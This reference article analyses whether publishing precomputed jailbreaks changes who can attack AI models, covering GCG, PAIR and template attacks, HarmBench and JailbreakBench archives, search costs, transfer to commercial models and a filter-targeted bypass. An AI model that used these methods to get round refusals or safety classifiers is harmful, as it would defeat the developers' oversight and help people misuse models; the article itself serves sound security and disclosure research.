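# Does publishing precomputed attacks change who can attack deployed AI models?

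## What a published attack saves an attacker

An adversarial example is an input altered or constructed to make an AI model give an output its developer meant to prevent. Finding one can take a lot of computing time or hours of a specialist's work, but reusing one that somebody else has found may only require copying and pasting. Researchers sometimes publish the finished inputs alongside their papers so that other laboratories can test models and defences without repeating the search. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can download the same files. Whether such a release enables people to carry out attacks they couldn't have carried out before depends on what had been stopping them.

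NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to work from 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that crafted messages could fool simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found ways to calculate inputs that would fool a model. They used the model's gradients, which show how its output shifts when each part of the input changes slightly, and had an optimiser adjust the input until the model's answer changed. The changes to a picture could be too small for a person to notice.

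Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons, and a jailbreak is an adversarial input that makes the model comply anyway. Jailbreaks do not always work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known techniques, drawn from papers and community reports, on eight models whose weights anyone can download. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the larger ones.

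### Searching for an attack and reusing one

Some people write jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a character. Others run programs that search for them, using gradients or a second language model that proposes and revises attempts. A precomputed attack is the text or image that either method produces, stored and shared so that others can use it without repeating the work.

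The search can be expensive, but the cost depends heavily on the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines the cost as what a thrifty attacker can expect to spend trying candidates one at a time until one works on a set share of requests in a field such as chemistry.

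A published attack also saves labour. UKTN (2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak and later needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Its testers are professionals, and a beginner might need weeks or never find one.

A stored attack is more useful to a stranger if it is general. NIST calls an attack universal if it works across many separate requests and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. Transfer matters because a gradient search needs the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, and most leading companies keep those private. An attacker can instead search on a downloadable model and try the result on a private one. Closed models are also harder to probe directly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because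 their providers monitor and restrict what users do. Someone who uses a published attack also avoids the exposure that comes with probing.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) went further, claiming that no method limited to sending inputs and reading outputs could then produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models, which left transfer as a major way to attack them. That has since changed. FAR.AI's attacker, who pays ordinary prices for access, broke two of the four models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Transfer is now one method among several, and a stored attack that worked on one model may well fail on another.

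### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A deployed model usually runs on its operator's computers, so the operator can log activity, ban users who seem malicious, filter inputs, repair weaknesses that attacks reveal, or withdraw the model. For example, after outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

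None of this applies to someone who has downloaded a model's weights. OpenAI could not have similarly taken back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues point out that any filter that comes with such a model is trivial to switch off. The developer also has no central way to observe what people do with their copies.

A jailbreak for a downloaded copy therefore keeps working indefinitely, but it saves its user little effort. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away or, if unable to do the training, download one of the thousands of text models whose safeguards have already been removed. Maple and colleagues say that attacks should be published with special care partly because some models can't be centrally patched. That care seems best justified when the attack also works on a hosted model, because there is usually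 an easier way to get around a downloaded model's safeguards.

### A simple model of entry

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and all the numbers in its worked example are invented. An attacker gains B if an attack succeeds, which happens with probability p. Finding the attack takes c in processor time and m in the attacker's own skill and hours. A further amount, k, covers what follows once the attack works: using the AI model's output, getting round bans, and risking punishment.

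Publication removes c and m. It may also lower the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, because defenders can read the file as well. The attacker's expected net gain is then:

- before publication: p₀B − c − m − k
- after publication: p₁B − k

The difference between the two is c + m − (p₀ − p₁)B, so publication makes attacking more attractive only if c + m exceeds (p₀ − p₁)B. A newcomer attacks only if p₁B exceeds k.

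Suppose B = $500, p₀ = 0.50, p₁ = 0.45 and c = $20. An expert can make the attack with no extra effort, so m = 0. For a novice, m = $300.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain before publication | $230 − k | −$70 − k |
| Net gain after publication | $225 − k | $225 − k |
| Change | −$5 | +$295 |

The expert loses slightly from publication, saving $20 on computing but losing $25 from reduced success. If the defenders' fix catches only the published input, the expert can make a fresh one and loses nothing. The novice would have lost money before publication even with k at zero, but now has a reason to attack unless k is above $225.

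Compute and skill are separate barriers, and a release can lower one without the other. If the published material saved the novice only the $20 of computing and still took $300 of skill to use, the novice would not attack. A tool that supplied the skill but left the $20 computing cost would make the attack worthwhile for any novice whose k was below $205. In this example nearly all the effect comes from m, but c can matter too. If c were FAR.AI's $14,000, even the expert would not search for an attack to win a $500 prize, and publication would make attacking worthwhile for both.

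Publication helps occasional attackers most. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values a criminal attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An attacker pays that cost only once and can spread it over many uses, whereas a published attack's lower success rate reduces the return on every attempt. In the example, the novice who uses the published attack saves $320 once but loses $25 per attempt. From the thirteenth attempt on, a private attack would have been the better investment, provided that heavy use did not expose it.

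The saving also depends on the attacker's alternatives. Suppose the novice already had a crude, free trick that worked 40% of the time, worth $200 − k. The published attack would then add $25, and the only newcomers would be people whose k lay between $200 and $225. Real attackers often use methods that need no search. NIST describes a case in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker ever using gradients to evade a detector. Neither case concerns language models, and successful evasion may go unnoticed, so these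 cases are a reason to ask about alternatives but don't show that searches never matter.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

The entry model represents everything defenders do as the fall from p₀ to p₁. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe analyze defenders' role in more detail in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), a theoretical account of when published research helps people who would misuse a technology more than it helps people who protect against misuse, and when it helps them less.

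Shevlane and Dafoe list two factors on the attackers' side. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it independently or sharing it among themselves. The second is whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read, which depends on how much the publication discloses, on its form, and on their own attention and ability. Publication therefore helps only attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the work but not skilled enough to have managed without it. People near the bottom of that zone are known in computer security as "script kiddies", who run attack programs they could not have written themselves. A finished attack extends the zone to less skilled people because it is so easy to use; in the entry model, it brings m close to zero.

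The same two factors apply to defenders, who gain nothing from a paper if they already knew its contents or cannot make use of them. Three more concern the cure:

- how many additional people will work on a solution once the problem is public
- whether an effective solution exists to be found
- how difficult and costly it is to spread that solution to everyone who needs it

The factors on this list tend to favour disclosing ordinary software flaws. Attackers may find the flaw on their own, so secrecy delays them only for a limited time. The vendor can usually write a patch and easily send it to most users in an update. This is why the common view in computer security is that disclosure, on balance, favours defence. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that the AI community had adopted both the concepts and the conclusions of that debate, and they doubted that the conclusions would hold for AI. Some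 misuse of AI exploits people and institutions, not code. If a technique makes forged video convincing, a vendor can't fix viewers' susceptibility to it with a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe advised looking at a broader set of neighbouring fields and making policy for AI's own problems, but they did not conclude that AI research should stay secret.

Jailbreaks of hosted models fall between the two. Distributing a fix is easier than with ordinary software, because the operator changes one service and every user gets the change at once, but finding a fix that lasts is much harder. NIST describes a long run of failed defences against adversarial examples. One pair of researchers bypassed ten detection methods, and another team broke thirteen published defences. An operator can block a particular string within hours and still be vulnerable to the next one made in the same way. In that situation, publication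 lowers p for people who copy the string but hardly changes it for people who can make their own.

Later authors disagree about which tradition to follow. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) criticizes research on attacks against language technology for falling short of the security norm that full disclosure should include working code. In its sample, 36% of the peer-reviewed papers were in effect closed-source. On this view, missing code slows down defenders, who must rebuild each attack before they can work against it, and attackers may benefit from the delay. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues instead withheld their attack prompts, templates and code from the public. They argue that disclosure decisions should consider whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the "effort, expertise, or resources" needed to exploit it. By design, a precomputed attack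 reduces all three to some degree, but the test does not address whether these requirements were holding any attackers back.

### More attackers, more attacks, earlier attacks

A release can do harm in different ways, and each needs its own evidence. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues distinguished the set of actors able to carry out an attack, the rate at which they carry it out and the range of plausible targets. They also noted that people may become more willing to attack if they feel safe from being traced, which is a fall in k in the entry model.

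*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division to calculate yearly risk from the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Ten people who attack ten times each make as many attempts as a hundred people who attack once, but only the second pattern suggests that more people have become able to attack. The number of actors is hard to estimate, however. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how AI would change each factor, the answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of actors or attempts, than for probabilities.

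A release may only save time for someone who would have developed the same attack anyway, letting them use it in January instead of March. If nobody fixes the weakness in between, the total harm may be much the same. If the operator would have fixed it in February, the release lets an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

If jailbreak attempts double in the week after an attack is published, the increase could come from new attackers, from existing attackers trying more often, or from attacks that would otherwise have happened later. Counting accounts instead of attempts gives a better estimate of the number of attackers, although one person can open many accounts. If attempts later fall below their old level, that suggests the release brought forward attacks that were coming anyway. If they stay high and come from people with no record of attacking before, new attackers become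 the more likely explanation.

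## HarmBench and other open collections of attacks on language models

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different ways of testing attacks in earlier work on automated red teaming, which means using a program to attack a model and find its weaknesses. These differences made the results nearly impossible to compare. Changing only the length of the target model's reply could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

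HarmBench, a public benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, standardizes how attacks on language models are tested. It has 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with an image attached, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment. An attack method turns each request into a finished input, called a test case. The target model answers it, and a classifier judges whether the answer fulfills the request. An attempt can succeed even if the model writes code full of errors, for example, because the benchmark measures whether safeguards hold, not how capable the model is. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would get anything useful.

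### What HarmBench released

HarmBench's first release, on 6 February 2024, compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Version 1.0 followed on 26 February and added precomputed test cases, according to the project's news log, which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Fork of HarmBench for getting R2D2 working*. The files are in *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024), a 10.4 GB archive that anyone can download. It contains finished inputs and the results needed to rebuild the tables of success rates. To save space, the team left out logs of intermediate attempts but invited readers to ask for them.

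Many of these inputs have only a narrow use. The basic form of GCG, the best-known gradient-based search, produces a separate input for each request and each model, so each input mostly helps someone who wants that request answered by that model. Two variants look for more general inputs. One finds a single string to use with many requests, and the other searches against four downloadable models at once in the hope that the string will work on others too. HarmBench also tested human-written templates that can hold any request, but people had already been sharing those online.

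The only use the team mentions for the files in the archive's notes is running comparisons. Researchers would want them because generating attacks can take a lot of computing time. Mazeika and colleagues describe GCG as extremely slow. One test case for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor. They left two other methods out of the benchmark because training a separate attacker model for every request would have exceeded their computing budget. They hoped that open data and code would let attacks and defences develop together, and they used GCG to train a more resistant model.

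In its impact statement, HarmBench addresses misuse mainly through the wording of the requests. The requests and the texts that accompany some of them were reviewed, and whatever might help a malicious reader was cut. For requests to reproduce copyrighted works, the release includes only hashes, which let a program recognize a text but not reconstruct it. HarmBench acknowledges "the potential for informing more sophisticated attacks" but argues that openness will lead to safer models. It does not discuss the stored attacks, which are the part of the release that could get a model to answer.

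### JailbreakBench and the problem of withheld prompts

Other researchers were more reluctant to publish their findings. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) argued that this made much of the field's work impossible to reproduce. Some papers withheld their prompts, some relied on private code, and some tested commercial models that their owners later changed. Websites where the public had collected jailbreaks had gone offline.

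JailbreakBench therefore includes an open collection of attack prompts. Each entry also gives the model's reply, the judge's verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries the attack made. The collection began with four attacks, tested on two downloadable models (Vicuna and Llama 2) and two commercial ones (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and the JailbreakBench team invited other researchers to submit more. The first version of their paper incorrectly stated that HarmBench had not released its attacks, and they later corrected this. HarmBench's archive probably attracted little notice at first, since even specialists building a similar collection apparently overlooked it.

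Chao and colleagues sent their prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing. They address misuse more directly than the HarmBench team did, giving three reasons for thinking the release would do more good than harm.

The first reason given for publishing the attacks is that the code for most jailbreak methods is already public, so malicious users can make their own prompts. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where attackers would get the knowledge even without the publication. Here, that applies only to people who can set up the code and pay for a processor to run it.

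JailbreakBench also argues that search engines already provide most of the information its 100 requests ask for. Mazeika and colleagues had run a small test of this. One of them spent ten minutes searching for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets, and found answers to 50% of those from AdvBench, 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct and none of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which refer to a specific accompanying text. AdvBench supplied 18% of JailbreakBench's requests, so search engines may answer about half of that part of the list. A bigger problem with the argument is that a general template also works with requests that aren't on the list, so the harmlessness of the 100 requests is little reassurance about what else somebody might ask with the same template.

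Their last reason is that developers can make models more resistant by training them on the stored prompts. This claimed benefit depends on how developers use the prompts.

### Measuring the compute barrier

JailbreakBench's records give a first idea of how many queries a search takes. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request on each of the two downloadable models, Vicuna and Llama 2. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, averaged 34 queries on Vicuna and 88 on Llama 2. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests and GCG on 80%. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on none and GCG on 3%.

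A fourth method, based on random search, averaged only 2 queries on Vicuna and 25 on Llama 2, and succeeded about 90% of the time on both. It started from a general template and a string that its developers had prepared beforehand, and Chao and colleagues did not count the queries used to prepare them. This earlier work may explain much of why the method needed so few queries, and people who use a precomputed attack are spared the same kind of work.

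Counting queries ignores differences in how much computation each one takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count arithmetic operations instead. They borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, where it means the computing effort needed to break a system. They gave each attack up to ten steps per request. At each step, the attack proposes a prompt, the target model replies and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The trial ends early if the judge finds a reply harmful. The total includes the operations of the target, the judge and any model that helps with the attack.

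Let R(λ) be the share of trials that have succeeded within λ steps, and C(λ) the average number of operations spent per request by then. Plotting R against C as λ increases produces a risk-compute curve. The main summary figure, compute to 50% risk, is the smallest amount of computing at which at least half the trials have succeeded:

C@0.5 = min { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }

If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, the figure is infinite, even though a longer search might reach 50%.

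Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small downloadable models on 200 HarmBench requests, repeating each run ten times. They used GCG, PAIR and a template method that picks at random from eight ready-made ways of disguising a request. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk for four of the models, in trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
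| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, intermediate version | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computing on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, while the template method needed less than three times as much. The templates were also more effective, breaking the 7-billion-parameter model on 94% of requests within ten steps, against 73% for GCG. They are in effect a small collection of precomputed attacks, made by people and already public, and an attacker who used them on these models would have had little reason to run a gradient search. The computing required also varied by subject. For one model with extra safety training, reaching 50% success took about five times as much computing for harassment as for cybercrime.

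However, free alternatives don't always work so well. Mazeika and colleagues found that plain requests with no attack succeeded 83% of the time on Zephyr 7B, whose developers had not trained it to avoid harmful outputs, and GCG raised this only to 90.5%. A stored GCG result was more useful against Llama 2 7B, where plain requests never succeeded and human-written templates succeeded 0.1% of the time, while GCG succeeded 34.5% of the time.

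### What the searches cost in dollars

Ehghaghi and colleagues needed about 3 to 10 hours to run GCG on 200 requests against one model, using one L40S, a mid-range data-centre processor. PAIR and the templates took half an hour to an hour. These times are a better basis for estimating the price than the operation counts, which leave out delays such as moving data in and out of memory. At its peak speed, the processor would perform 400 trillion operations in about a second, but the GCG runs averaged one to three minutes per request.

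Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the L40S from $1.55 an hour. Thunder Compute, which also rents out processors, compared providers in November 2026 and found prices from $1.09 to $3.50. At $1.55, GCG cost 2 to 8 cents per request, and PAIR and the templates each cost less than a cent.

Ten steps is a very short search for GCG, though, compared with the 500 in JailbreakBench's GCG runs. HarmBench's figure of 20 minutes per test case is a better guide to the cost of a full search, and Thunder Compute gives a range of $1.09 to $5.03 an hour for the A100. The table below is this reference's own calculation. It uses $1.55 an hour for the ten-step searches and the A100 range for the full ones.

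| Task | Processor time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step GCG, one request | 1–3 minutes | $0.02–0.08 |
| Ten-step GCG, 200 requests, one model | 3–10 hours | $5–16 |
| Ten-step GCG, 200 requests, nine models, ten runs each | 270–900 hours | $420–1,400 |
| Full GCG, one request | 20 minutes | $0.36–1.68 |
| Full GCG, HarmBench's 400 text requests, one model | 133 hours | $145–670 |
| Full GCG, 400 requests, 19 models | 2,533 hours | $2,800–12,700 |

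Mazeika and colleagues report results for basic GCG on 19 models. The figure in the last row is probably too low because it is calculated as if all 19 had 7 billion parameters, and several are larger. It also covers only one of the 18 methods.

Failed searches raise the average cost of a prompt that works. If 34.5% of searches against Llama 2 7B succeed, as in HarmBench's tests, a working prompt costs about $1 to $5 on average. With JailbreakBench's success rate of 3%, and assuming the same 20 minutes per search, it would cost $12 to $56. Chao and colleagues think that GCG did worse in their tests than in earlier ones mainly because they chose harder requests and a stricter judge. In their comparison, their judge agreed with human experts 90.7% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier did so 78.3% of the time. The higher figure may therefore be closer to what an attacker would pay for an answer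 that a person would recognize as harmful. These are averages over many requests, so someone with one particular request might succeed on the first search or never succeed.

Someone who wants a single attack prompt for a small downloadable model saves very little computing by taking it from an archive. The computing cost, c in the entry model, is at most a few tens of dollars and often under five. The archive may save them more in effort, since running GCG means renting a processor and getting research software to work on it. But someone who can't do that would probably find it easier to use a public template than to search 10.4 GB of test cases.

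By contrast, a research group that wants to compare a new attack with GCG on all 19 models would have to repeat more than 2,500 hours of searching if it didn't have the stored results. That would take about 15 weeks on a single A100. The files might save a small university group thousands of dollars. Researchers testing a new model can try the stored inputs on it, but they still have to run a new search to find out how well that model resists a search aimed at it.

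These prices apply to models of up to about 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. The two hardest models in FAR.AI's tests cost at least about $14,000 to jailbreak, so publishing a working universal jailbreak for them would remove a financial barrier for most people. HarmBench and JailbreakBench contain nothing comparable, because the commercial models they first covered, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, date from 2024 or earlier.

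### Whether searching is getting cheaper

A stored attack saves less money as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

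That estimate concerns the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which can fall without the cost of attack search falling. Someone who wants the same score for less money can switch to a newer, more efficient model. But a gradient search against Llama 2 has to run Llama 2, so its cost depends on the search method and the hourly price of processor time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year rental contracts for the H100, a more powerful processor than the A100, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

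Epoch AI's measurements apply more closely to methods like PAIR, which can use a cheaper model of the same quality to write the prompts. The target models have changed too. The UK's AI Security Institute now needs much longer to break the newest ones, so the cost of attacking them may rise even while older models become cheaper to attack.

If attack search became 13 times cheaper in a year, someone running a single full search would save at most about $1.55, which is unlikely to affect anyone's decision to attack. The upper cost estimate for GCG on 19 models would fall from $12,700 to just under $1,000. Many more research groups could then afford to run the searches themselves, and withholding the stored results would cost them less.

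## Whether stored attacks work on models in service

A downloaded attack helps its user only if it works on the model they want to misuse. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often attacks found on one model work on others.

### The 2023 claim

Much of the belief that attacks transfer between models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG. The researchers ran the search on two families of small downloadable models, Vicuna and Guanaco, with 25 harmful requests. Each search produced a suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string that goes after the request. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests, counting a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

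| Model | No attack | One suffix | Best of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of four strings worked on it. For Google's PaLM 2, any one of eight replies to the same input could count, which inflates its success rates relative to the other models'. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked best on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If they were right, the GPT-3.5 results are a poor guide to models whose outputs Vicuna didn't learn from.

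Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They predicted on the paper's website that some of the exact strings would eventually stop working. They still released the research in full, arguing that any dedicated team could have discovered the method and that people were already sharing hand-written jailbreaks, so the release would add relatively little harm for the time being.

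When the paper was new, at least one of its published strings worked for someone outside the research. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a blog post about the paper, Willison described trying the string on ChatGPT and getting the expected result. OpenAI had been notified in advance but had not yet blocked it.

### Later attempts at reuse

Other researchers had much less success. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts. In their early results, suffixes worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B, compared with over 95% in the 2023 paper. When a reader asked about the gap, they explained that they had reused existing suffixes without optimising them again for the model and the prompt. They had relied too much on the claim that suffixes transfer. With a fresh search for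 each prompt, the success rate rose to 85.5%.

The new suffixes in that comparison were fitted to both the model and the individual prompt, so it doesn't show how well a fresh general-purpose suffix would have done. Stored text can still work. One hand-written role-play prompt succeeded on 96.6% of requests to Vicuna 13B and on at least 68% for each of the other three models, though all four were small and fairly easy to jailbreak.

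Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer more systematically in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the GCG search on the same groups of source models that Zou and colleagues used, then tried the new suffixes on 13 downloadable models. They used Llama Guard, a classifier that labels replies as harmful or harmless, to measure how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful replies. For Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. Suffixes did not reliably transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

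The resistant models had all undergone preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only on example answers refused most plain requests but were much easier to attack with a suffix. Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 result for GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

Attacks can also transfer better from one model to another than in reverse. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Some suffixes failed on the prompt they were made for but succeeded on others. Someone who downloads a suffix therefore has little way of knowing whether it will work without trying it.

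### Tests on recent commercial models

The same asymmetry appears among larger models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) studies prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. It reports that injections that had hijacked GPT-5 on a task also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. Both figures leave out injections that failed on the source model, so they don't reflect how hard it was to find one that worked on GPT-5.

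If jailbreaks behave the same way, the most useful attacks to download would be those found on the most resistant models. Public archives mostly contain attacks found on less resistant models, because researchers run gradient searches on small models that they can download. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the harder transfer, from a less resistant model to more resistant ones, by making attack images on a model with 7 billion parameters. Compared with no attack, the new method's image raised the success rate on GPT-5 from 24% to 26% and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%. The researchers attributed the weak transfer to the difference in size, but lacked the computing power to try a much larger source model.

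Some results are far better for attackers. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports a 76% success rate for transferred suffixes on GPT-4o. In *Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2025), one fixed prompt produced at least one unsafe output, as judged by Llama Guard 4, in more than 90 of 100 tries on most of the leading models tested. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted it. So a stored attack could still work on many commercial models in mid-2025, at least by a lenient measure of success.

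Success rates are much lower on 2026 models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed, published ways of disguising a request to 7,826 harmful requests, making 46,956 attempts on each of two Anthropic models. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, rated it harmful. The disguises succeeded 80 times on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if every success involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on about 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. By contrast, in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, ready-made disguises broke a small Qwen model on 94% of requests.

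Franco also tested TAP, a more elaborate relative of PAIR. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. About half of its successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, so when a fresh attack worked, it often took little searching. A stored attack therefore saves less work, at least for someone able to run the software.

These rates may be too low because the judges saw only the replies that an earlier automatic check had flagged. But Franco queried the models without the extra filters and monitoring that a company may use in its own products, and those would make real attacks harder.

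### Why a stored attack stops working

Stored attacks may stop working when a company replaces the model. In the 2023 tests, the four suffixes together succeeded on 47.9% of requests to Claude 1 but only 2.1% of requests to its successor, Claude 2. But a newer model isn't always harder to attack. In Franco's tests, a single persuasive rewording worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1. The prompts for Fable 5.1 came from a newer model than those for Fable 5, which may explain part of the increase. Still, an operator can't assume that an attack that fails on today's model will also fail on the next one.

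The operator can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. GCG's suffixes are easy to filter because they look so unlike ordinary writing. Anthropic screens exchanges with some Claude models for dangerous content, using separate models it calls Constitutional Classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study by Anthropic staff, Zhu, Wang and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks from outside testers, government institutes and published research. Most of them did not get past the current filter.

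The main exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Zhu and colleagues optimised against the filter itself. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the filter 92–100% of the time, depending on which of three Claude models was behind it. A single search produced 135 reusable strings, and the researchers picked one at random for each question. An outsider with that list could have skipped the search. But the strings were new and aimed at the filter then in use, so we can't tell from this result how long they would keep working once Anthropic retrained it.

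Banning an account leaves the attack as effective as before, but the user has to get another account and risk losing that one too. In the entry model, a ban raises k, the cost of carrying on after finding an attack, while a new model or filter lowers p, the chance of success. Publication may make bans easier, since an operator that knows the exact string can search its logs for it. None of these experiments measured how often companies ban people for using known jailbreaks, so it's hard to say how much bans help.

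In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues complained that companies change many influential models without announcing it, sometimes in response to newly released attacks. They concluded that reproducing results on these models had become nearly impossible. Outsiders may not know which version they are testing, or which filters surround it.

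Zou and colleagues reported a 46.9% success rate on GPT-4 with their best set of suffixes in 2023, but Meade and colleagues found little transfer a year later. The new suffixes may have been worse, the choice of requests may have affected the results, or OpenAI may have blocked this kind of attack in the meantime. Because of this last possibility, Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from their results on commercial models. A success rate from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what a stored attack can do now, and a failure today doesn't prove that the attack was harmless when it came out.

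### Downloaded copies

This decay does not affect an unchanged downloaded copy of a model, so researchers can use one as a fixed target for repeating one another's experiments. Someone who wants harmful output from a downloaded model can remove its refusals instead of jailbreaking it. Franco's study, for example, used versions of Qwen with their refusals already removed, running on local computers, to write its attacks.

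Users of a chatbot built on an open-weight model can't retrain the copy on the business's servers, but they can download the same weights and search for an attack on their own computers, without risking an account ban. An attack that works on the public weights doesn't have to transfer to another model, so it should keep working on the chatbot until the business changes the model, its instructions or its filters. Stored attacks on open-weight models are probably most useful against services like this, but these transfer studies did not test such services.

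### The quality of jailbroken answers

An attacker also needs the answer to be any good. Few people can judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, approached the question indirectly. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses, counting only the questions it doesn't refuse:

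tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a drop from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In mathematics, the tax reached 92% for methods that rewrite the prompt, such as PAIR and TAP, while the best attacks had little or no tax. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes.

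Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in stronger models. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

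For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score. Someone who just pastes in a prompt would probably get worse answers. The questions were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous requests an attacker would make.

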